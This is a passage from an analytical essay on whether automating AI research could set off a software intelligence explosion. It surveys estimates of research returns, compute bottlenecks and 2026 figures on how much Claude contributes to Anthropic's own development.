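or r > 1/γ. If doubling effective computing power added only 41 per cent to the workforce, γ would be 0.5 and r would have to be above 2. An estimate of 1.25 for software would then fall short, although the same estimate clears the threshold when γ is 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's case for strong growth therefore depends on γ as well as on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

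Even if r is below 1, a weaker claim can still be true, because progress can be rapid without accelerating. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 1.25, which makes r 0.8, and that automating research suddenly cuts the doubling time to one month. Progress then slows, with each doubling taking 19 per cent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes almost five months. But the ten doublings together take only about 25 months and raise capability a thousandfold. Progress would remain faster than one doubling every 18 months for more than seven years.

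The formula can also have a singularity that is decades away. With λ at 1 and β at 0.9, r is 1.11, and if capability had been doubling every five years before the crossover, the singularity would be 68 years away. The decelerating case is more urgent for governments and companies to prepare for. Thorstad's objection makes sustained acceleration harder to defend, but it is much weaker against a short period of very fast progress, which depends mainly on the size of the initial jump in research effort.

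## What has been measured about returns to AI software research

On fixed hardware, AI software can keep speeding up its own progress only if r is above 1. Economists can estimate r before machines take over the research, because there is some record of the effort people have put into improving AI software over the years and the progress they have made. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls software research "arguably the closest proxy" for the kind of research that matters here. Most estimates are somewhat above 1. But nearly all cover periods when researchers' computing power was also growing every year, and r would probably have been lower without that growth.

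### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide growth in output by growth in research input, which is the method that gave an r of about 5 for chips. Suppose the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given standard halves ten times in ten years, making the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Then r is 10/5 = 2 if the number of researchers doubles five times over the same period, and 1 if it doubles ten times.

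Measuring efficiency at a fixed standard excludes improvements that come only from training a system on more chips. But researchers also use chips to test their ideas, and the number available to them has grown. Suppose that the computing power available for experiments doubles 15 times in the same ten years, and that people and computers count equally towards research input. The combined input then doubles ten times, halfway between five and 15, so r is 1 for people and computers together. If computing power stops growing, doubling the number of researchers produces only half a doubling of the combined input, so r for researchers alone is 0.5, a quarter of the estimate from headcount.

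Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r in this narrower sense, for extra research labour with a roughly constant stock of computers. They note that this gives a lower value than the method of Bloom and colleagues, who counted all research spending. Correcting for this properly also requires real weights for people and computers, which depend on how AI companies divide their research budgets. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research.

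Estimating r by dividing output growth by input growth can mislead even when the data are good. A field with a constant number of researchers would still make some progress, and dividing its output growth by zero input growth would give an infinite r. The method works best when inputs and outputs have both grown exponentially for a long time. Otherwise, estimating r requires fitting Jones's equation to the whole history of a field, which takes far more data.

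### Five kinds of software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried both methods on five kinds of software. Two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), are AI as most people now understand it. The other three are the chess program Stockfish, SAT solvers (which work out whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once) and linear programming (a way of finding the best use of limited resources).

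| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Simple estimate of r | Model-based estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Stockfish | – | 2.4 | 0.825 | about 0.58–1.07 |

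The Stockfish interval is calculated from the reported standard error of 0.15, while the other intervals were reported directly. Only the SAT solver interval lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had a single figure for progress in every field except chess, the average doubling time over a period of between four and 21 years. One figure can't determine all the unknowns in Jones's equation, so they began with a wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1 and with a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the figure to narrow it. They estimate a better than 75 per cent chance that r is above 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only a little better than an even chance for linear programming. The results depend on the starting assumptions, and they warn that the intervals don't account for the possibility that the equation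 is wrong.

The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. It uses a two-year doubling time that nobody measured directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho inferred it from the doubling time of Moore's law and a statement in an earlier study's abstract that better algorithms had done at least as much for SAT solvers as better hardware. They add that progress has been much faster on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

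The data for Stockfish are much better, with 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Each new version plays better than the last on the same computer. The developers know that doubling a computer's speed adds about 99 rating points, so they can convert a gain in rating into an equivalent gain in speed. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and research input by 23 per cent, which gives the simple estimate of 2.4. Fitting the equation to the full history gives 0.825, about a third as much.

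Research input here means the number of tests the project ran each day on its shared testing system. This is closer to a count of experiments than a count of people, so we can infer little from the result about what more researchers could do with the same computers. The history also includes a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value of 1 or slightly more.

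For comparison, they applied the same approach to productivity in the whole American economy and got an r of about 0.25. But they could not show from the data, with statistical confidence, that the number of researchers had affected productivity. This counts against treating the low figure as a warning about AI, and against relying on any r from a field where nobody has shown that the chosen measure of effort has an effect.

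### From a range of 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2

The best-known attempt to turn such figures into a forecast for AI is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the rate of improvement in AI software "likely outpaces" the growth of the research effort behind it.

Eth and Davidson first collected estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. OpenAI had found that training an image recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. For language models, Epoch had estimated a doubling time of eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. This estimate leaves out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as fine-tuning. An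 informal analysis of the cost of running language models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, but that figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for both training and running models.

They did not use this six-month figure directly in their estimate of r, which they based mainly on Epoch's value of 1.4 for computer vision, with less weight on its results for the other four fields. They added a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm had improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7 per cent a year. The ratio of the two rates gives an r of 4. They advised taking this result with "an especially large grain of salt".

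They then raised the estimate to allow for two kinds of progress that the data don't cover. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, so counting them might up to double r. Counting new abilities, as well as old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

But computing power was growing while all these fields progressed. To allow for constant hardware, Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, which runs from half the threshold value of 1 to twice it. Forethought still considers a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" on constant hardware, but says that nobody can be confident either way. The claim that software progress has outpaced research effort describes a period when hardware was growing, so it supports the earlier range of 1 to 4 much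 better than the range of 0.5 to 2. Eth and Davidson reached both ranges largely by judgement, because nobody had measured any of the three adjustments.

### How fast AI software improves

Newer estimates of software progress are mostly higher than earlier ones. Progress is hard to estimate partly because AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any given test, which then can't distinguish later systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a statistical method to place many tests and models on one scale, so they can compare models that never took the same test. They describe their estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Chan and colleagues take from this work a doubling time of about 4.5 months for training efficiency, or roughly a sixfold gain each year.

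Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a slower rate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is a modest standard, and they say a fuller account would include models' practical abilities and how gains depend on scale.

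The table shows the value of r that each figure implies under two assumptions about research input. One assumption is that input doubles every year, which is close to the growth in computer vision, where the simple estimate implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. A narrower group, such as the staff of the leading companies, could have grown faster because it started smaller.

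| What became more efficient | Doubling time | Gain per year | r if input doubles yearly | r if input triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to match GPT-2 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 8.9 months | 2.5-fold | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 (Epoch) | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Training or running models (Forethought) | 6 months | 4-fold | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Training across many tests (Ho and colleagues) | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 2.67 | 1.68 |
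| Running language models (informal analysis) | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 3.33 | 2.10 |

The estimates of r in the table run from 0.85 to 3.33. Uncertainty within a single study can matter almost as much. If input doubled every year, Epoch's interval of five to 14 months for language models would allow any r from 0.86 to 2.4.

The spread is much wider across individual tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. Part of this decline comes from cheaper hardware, but if all of it came from software and research input doubled every year, r would be 3.2 on the slowest task and 9.8 on the fastest. The same researchers produced both improvements, so neither value could serve as the r for AI research as a whole. Choosing a single value requires deciding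 how much weight to give each task.

A higher estimate of efficiency growth doesn't necessarily imply a higher r, because a new study may also revise the estimate of research input. If a company doubled its research staff in the same year that efficiency gains sped up, the extra staff might explain the extra progress without any change in r. But published estimates of efficiency and effort are hard to compare because they usually come from different sources, cover different years and define the field differently.

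### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill say that the data and assumptions behind the debate are "shakier than most people realize". According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's own estimates of r in three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill again measured effort by counting people who had published papers in each subfield.

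Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after AI systems have taken over all the research. They average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and therefore an r of about 1.4. They assume the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

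The result depends heavily on λ, which the data hardly determine. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies useful research by 2.6. Jones's λ is at most 1, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the forces that could slow an explosion. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the 17 months to 23. With the values from *GATE*, which give an r of 1.25, progress would take more than six years to become ten times as fast. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ in *Estimating Idea Production* runs from 0.29 to 6.02, which allows all these values.

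Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of research, but a sudden supply of machine researchers might speed it up at once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that this first jump would make software progress between two and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. Such a jump shortens every doubling by the same factor but leaves r unchanged.

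In July 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published a theoretical paper on feedback between hardware and software research. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. It gives conditions for explosive growth, but telling whether AI research meets them still requires measurements.

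Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has added around 9 per cent to research productivity since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. They call this a rough calculation and think the figure has been rising.

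A result below their threshold today does not show that r is below 1. If r is 1.4, growth speeds up only once machines do about 72 per cent of the research, so an explosion could still happen later in a world that looks much like the present one. The estimate is still useful because it uses evidence about AI systems at work, while the others use only the record of human researchers.

These studies share evidence and researchers, so they do not independently confirm one another. Forethought took its main evidence from Epoch's work, Ho worked on both *Estimating Idea Production* and the 2025 figures, Eth and Davidson are among Chan's 21 co-authors, and Whitfill also worked with Cunningham. If counting authors is a poor way to measure research effort, most of the estimates share that error.

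### What counting authors leaves out

Counting authors treats each person who publishes on a subject as one unit of effort. It leaves out people at companies who don't publish, and it ignores changes in the average researcher's ability. The count also depends on how the field is defined. If people working on language or chips contributed to better computer vision, a count of vision authors misses their effort. Because the method uses growth rates, missing effort affects r only if its share of the total changes.

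Small errors in the measured growth rate of research input are enough to change the conclusion about r. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, and the number of authors, a proxy for research input, doubled about every 13 months. The simple estimate of r would be exactly 1 if the true input had doubled every nine months, and about 2 if it had doubled every 18 months.

A harder problem is that researchers had more computing power each year, so a study that attributes all software progress to people will overstate what people can do alone. Chan and colleagues add that some improvements are worthwhile only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

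Suppose a new method makes no difference to a small model but cuts the compute needed to train a large one by a factor of ten. A company that moves from small models to large ones will record a tenfold gain in software efficiency, even if nobody has a new idea that year. On fixed hardware, the company would not make that move, and the gain would not appear. Forethought makes the related point that each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy improvements to find, which would run out sooner if the scale stopped changing.

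Some omissions would make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the main phase of training, so they leave out gains from better fine-tuning and better tools for using a finished model. Chan and colleagues also note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, models that treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers could underestimate how much it adds to research.

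### From human researchers to machines

All the estimates of r describe what people achieved, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. Most of the estimates also measure training efficiency, but the number of machine researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of running a trained model, which may improve at a different rate and with different returns. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the two are.

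Even a precise estimate of r from past data would not settle what happens if a company's computers could suddenly do the work of millions of researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested equations like Jones's mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. The research workforce would grow far faster than that. Some problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available, so a rule that works when a field grows by a tenth might fail when it grows a thousandfold.

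The measurements do not show whether r is above or below 1. For AI software itself, most central estimates from the years of growing computing power are above 1, which is some evidence that diminishing returns have not been steep. But Forethought halves r to allow for constant hardware. Without Forethought's upward adjustments, this would lower the estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.72 and the three central estimates from Ho and Whitfill to between 0.6 and 0.95. Forethought also thinks that improvements missing from the data could double r, which would cancel out the halving.

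Another study of published papers would probably not resolve this uncertainty, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. AI companies could also learn a lot from their own records of how much computing power each research team used and what it found.

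## Whether the machine's own research effort grows with its capability

Falling recalcitrance produces a singularity in Bostrom's example only because he also assumes that the system does twice as much useful research each time its capability doubles. More efficient software could have this effect by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. But the extra researchers add less if they repeat one another's work or have to wait for people or experiments that they can't speed up.

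### More copies on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the mechanism as a formula for the amount of research labour, L:

L = H + A × K / c

H is the number of human researchers and A is the efficiency of the AI software. K is the computing power that runs the AI, and c is the amount one AI researcher needs when A is 1. The formula assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human researcher can.

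Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the total number of researchers rises from 2,000 to 3,000, a 50% increase. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, the total is 101,000, and the next doubling of efficiency almost doubles it. Bostrom's equation has the same pattern, with a fixed contribution from outsiders and a growing one from the system.

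The company might not start with equal numbers of human and AI researchers. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. The system's share of the effort would then jump far past the crossover without any further gain in efficiency.

### Whether copies add like new colleagues

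A thousand copies of one researcher may not be worth a thousand different researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson set γ to 1, which assumes that each copy adds as much as the last. Critics object that copies share the same blind spots, while new colleagues bring different training and ideas. A few copies of a good engineer might add output nearly in proportion to their number, but a company staffed entirely by that engineer would suffer from groupthink. These critics argue that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, and that asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't make the final idea five times as good.

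Kirk-Giannini replies that the copies would work on different problems, so five attempts at one problem is the wrong comparison. Copies as flexible as people could also retrain and think of new ideas. He adds that human hiring has diminishing returns too, because a company that keeps hiring has to take less able people, whereas the thousandth copy is as able as the first.

Copying avoids the fall in average ability that comes with hiring, but it probably makes duplicated thinking worse, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for machines that could replace researchers. If r is 1.4, as recent estimates for AI software suggest, growth is hyperbolic only if γ is above 0.71. Each doubling of effective computing power would then have to add at least 64 per cent to the research workforce. The critics therefore need to show only a moderate loss in the value of added copies.

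Bostrom's own example can tolerate a much larger loss, because it assumes that percentage gains never get harder. If the system's effort rises as I^γ, the equation becomes

dI/dt = kI(1 + I^γ)

and the singularity comes 18/γ months after the crossover. With γ at 0.5, so that a system four times as capable does only twice the research, the formula reaches infinity after 36 months instead of 18. With γ at 0.1 it takes 15 years, although a thousandfold gain takes a little over six. Strict proportionality matters less to the existence of a singularity in this example than to its date.

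### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more general claim in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 rounds, the latest machine is a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

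This is a weaker assumption than Bostrom's. If every round takes the same time, growth is only exponential, which is how Thorstad says Chalmers models an intelligence explosion. In terms of the rate equation, the thesis would hold if effort rose with capability and recalcitrance stayed constant. Each percentage gain could get harder, as long as the designer's ability rose as fast as the difficulty.

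Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability seems small on a wide enough scale, but Turing helped invent the computer, and most people have invented nothing comparable.

Thorstad argues that Chalmers has not given enough support for growth on the scale he has in mind. Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so proportionality would have to hold over an enormous range. Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find long before the end of that range. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries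 increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

If the difficulty of further improvement grew faster than the machines' ability, the chain could stop early. For example, if each machine's percentage improvement on its designer were half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), no machine in the series would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who built the first.

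The drug and crop figures show that problems got harder, but not how much more a better researcher could have achieved. The thesis depends on the balance between the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the researchers. The comparison with Turing is weak evidence about that balance because it covers a narrow range of ability and the early years of a new field. Thorstad is right that it can't support a claim about machines far above the human level. His own examples don't refute the thesis either, because the researchers in them didn't become more intelligent as the problems became harder.

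### When a tenth of the work can't go faster

Even perfect copies can't accelerate research if they have to wait for something else. Amdahl's law says that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and one of those weeks consists of work that only people can do. Machines that finish the other nine weeks' work instantly will make the project ten times as fast, and better machines will make no further difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's AI system, Claude, now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

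Applying the same limit to Bostrom's example removes the singularity. Total effort can never exceed ten times what the outsiders supplied alone. Since the outsiders doubled capability every 18 months and recalcitrance still falls as 1/I, capability eventually doubles every 1.8 months, but never faster. The table shows our calculations for other shares of work that machines can't speed up.

| Share of work that machines can't speed up | Maximum total effort | Shortest doubling time | Thousandfold gain |
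|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bostrom) | No limit | No limit | 18 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 5.5 days | 20 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.8 months | 34 months |
| 50% | Twice | 9 months | 99 months |

A small bottleneck therefore makes little difference to how long a thousandfold gain takes, even though it turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth. Ruling out a fast or moderate takeoff on Bostrom's assumptions requires a large bottleneck, or a smaller one if percentage gains also get harder, because growth then slows once effort reaches its limit. At that limit, if each doubling took 14 per cent more research than the last, as it did for computer chips, it would also take 14 per cent longer.

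A bottleneck may also shrink as machines become more capable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology has two separate effects. It lets each unit of computing power do more research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example above, suppose the human share starts at a tenth and halves every time capability doubles. The ceiling on effort then rises as fast as the system approaches it, and the singularity returns, after 19.8 months instead of 18. Whether the singularity returns depends on how fast the human share falls, not on its size at the crossover.

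Other bottlenecks come from the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves only one of the algorithms a system depends on. If two steps in training each use half the computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Some routines are also close to a natural limit, and one that runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the results, such as making a trained model run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model.

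Using one number for capability combines abilities that may improve at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" ability to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ability feeds back into research. It could improve faster and faster while the broad abilities improved slowly, perhaps because nobody had the data to train them. Bostrom's I would then be a good measure of the machine's research effort but not of its other abilities.

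### Computing power for experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company can't run a thousand times as many tests just because it has a thousand times as many researchers. How much this limits research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits how much research gets done.

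The next table shows how much a company gains from a thousand times as many researchers with no extra computing power for experiments. We calculated the gains with Whitfill and Wu's formula, giving researchers and computing power equal weight.

| σ | Gain in useful research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for an explosion for each range of σ. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, the usual threshold. If σ is exactly 1 and computing power has half the weight, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, each percentage improvement in software would have to be easier than the last. In that case even a fixed team of people could set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

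To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. The more strongly the companies shifted from people to computers, the easier it must be to replace one with the other. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting the number of nearly full-size tests a company could run instead of its raw computing power. Leading AI models have grown enormously, so each such test takes far more computing power than it used to. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

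The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Each result survived their checks, but the data are poor. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

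Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, that 90 per cent of its research and development computing went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Experiments would then have used nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant. The version that counts experiments is more vulnerable to this bias, because a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

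Defenders of a software explosion reply that researchers can get by with fewer large experiments if they think harder about which ones to run and test ideas on small models first. If results from models a thousandth of full size carry over to large ones, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. This is a one-off gain, however. To keep removing the bottleneck, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones.

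Forethought also replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This works if researchers can keep learning from models about as capable as today's. But if software becomes ten times as efficient and the company uses the gain to train more capable models on the same number of chips, a full-size experiment takes as much computing power as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must involve models as capable as the best ones available. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed.

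AI companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, possibly with AI workers in place of people to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the most detailed public figures so far on how much AI contributes to its own development. Its prototype R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads",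 completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the leading share at 1 per cent in March, so almost all of the rise took place in the five months to August.

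Anthropic produced these figures itself by studying Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A share of the work is also different from a share of the effort in Bostrom's sense. If the 26 per cent that Claude led had taken no human time, and the rest had gone no faster, research would have sped up by only 35 per cent. Time spent on supervision lowers that figure, and Claude's help with other tasks raises it. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* said it was unclear from the disclosure how close the company thinks it is to a model that can build its own successor.

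Anthropic also tracks how quickly its models improve. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company launched the same month, reports no sustained doubling of that pace. The two findings are compatible, because AI can take over many tasks without doubling the pace if people still do the slowest ones, experiments limit the pace, or the problems are getting harder.

Anthropic's main internal platform provides similar evidence. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on it at any one time in August. If each had added as much as a new researcher, progress should have sped up many times over. This shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of optimisation power. The assumption that copies add research effort in proportion to their number could still hold, because it concerns machines that can replace a researcher completely.

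A newer outside assessment gives more support for acceleration. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that an independent group had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the group as METR and describes the finding more narrowly. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Brinsa complains that the public received the verdict without the evidence.

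Even if this judgement is right, it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic could have progressed faster because it hired people or bought chips more quickly than before. An acceleration in narrow abilities would also appear first on well-specified tasks.

### How near the crossover is

At the crossover, research effort is twice what it would be without the system, so estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers roughly indicate how far away the crossover is.

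In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its low-confidence best guess is that AI made research labour about 1.55 times as fast, and it suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. A METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

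| Estimate | Speed-up | AI's share of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4–2 times | 29–50% |
| Redwood Research | 1.55 times | 35% |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 times | 75% |

We calculated the shares from the speed-ups. Only the staff estimate puts Anthropic clearly past the crossover, and it is the least credible of the three. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey in a risk report from February, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. The table leaves out chips and discoveries from outside the company, which Bostrom counts as part of everyone else's effort. Including them would lower AI's share.

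Passing the crossover would not by itself make progress accelerate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, because each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index was adding about 9 per cent to research productivity instead of the necessary 15. The 15 per cent comes from a condition that multiplies three numbers, whose product must be above 1:

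returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency

They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research input had both been roughly tripling every year. Past results suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady, so each point must add roughly 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

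Cunningham and colleagues calculated the 9 per cent a point by spreading the fourfold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At that rate, doubling efficiency would add only about 48 per cent to research effort, less than half the increase the loop requires. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Using Redwood's figure of 1.55 instead gives about 3 per cent a point.

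The conclusion is less secure if the returns to research are higher than 1. At 1.4, the threshold would fall to about 11 per cent. At 2, it would fall below 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would be enough for acceleration, though Redwood's figure would still be much too low. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution remains below the threshold but is probably approaching it.

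One way to check this without asking staff how productive they feel is to look at a company's budget. If the company spends its money efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues combine this share with an estimate of how far a more capable model can replace a larger number of weaker ones. On their figures, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold. The estimate behind this range dates from 2023 and may no longer hold.

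No company publishes that share, but it has been rising quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it can't have been more than 1 per cent at the start. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes shows daily AI spending by the median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

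## How long each round of improvement takes

In Bostrom's equation, every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to train the better model or manufacture the better chip before it can help with the next improvement. This delay lengthens an intelligence explosion, and if the delay can't shrink towards zero, capability never reaches infinity.

### Doublings that halve in length

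The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built an early model of an intelligence explosion in 1985. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* describes it as a model of a research community of people and AI systems that grew as it spent money on ever cheaper computing power. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord draws a simple series from Solomonoff's work. If computers have been doubling in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers then takes over the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before because the AI speeds up with the computers. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years.

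If every small gain takes effect at once, the equation is dI/dt = kI², where k is ln 2 / 2 per year, and the singularity comes after 2 / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years. The series takes longer because the researchers work at their original speed for all of the first two years. In the smooth version they are already 10 per cent faster when the design is 10 per cent better, so the first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two. Each later doubling is also 28 per cent shorter than the corresponding one in the series.

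The gap depends on how much improvement the researchers wait for before switching to new machines. The table shows our calculations for the same starting pace.

| Gain with each new machine | Length of the first round | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | – | 2.89 years |
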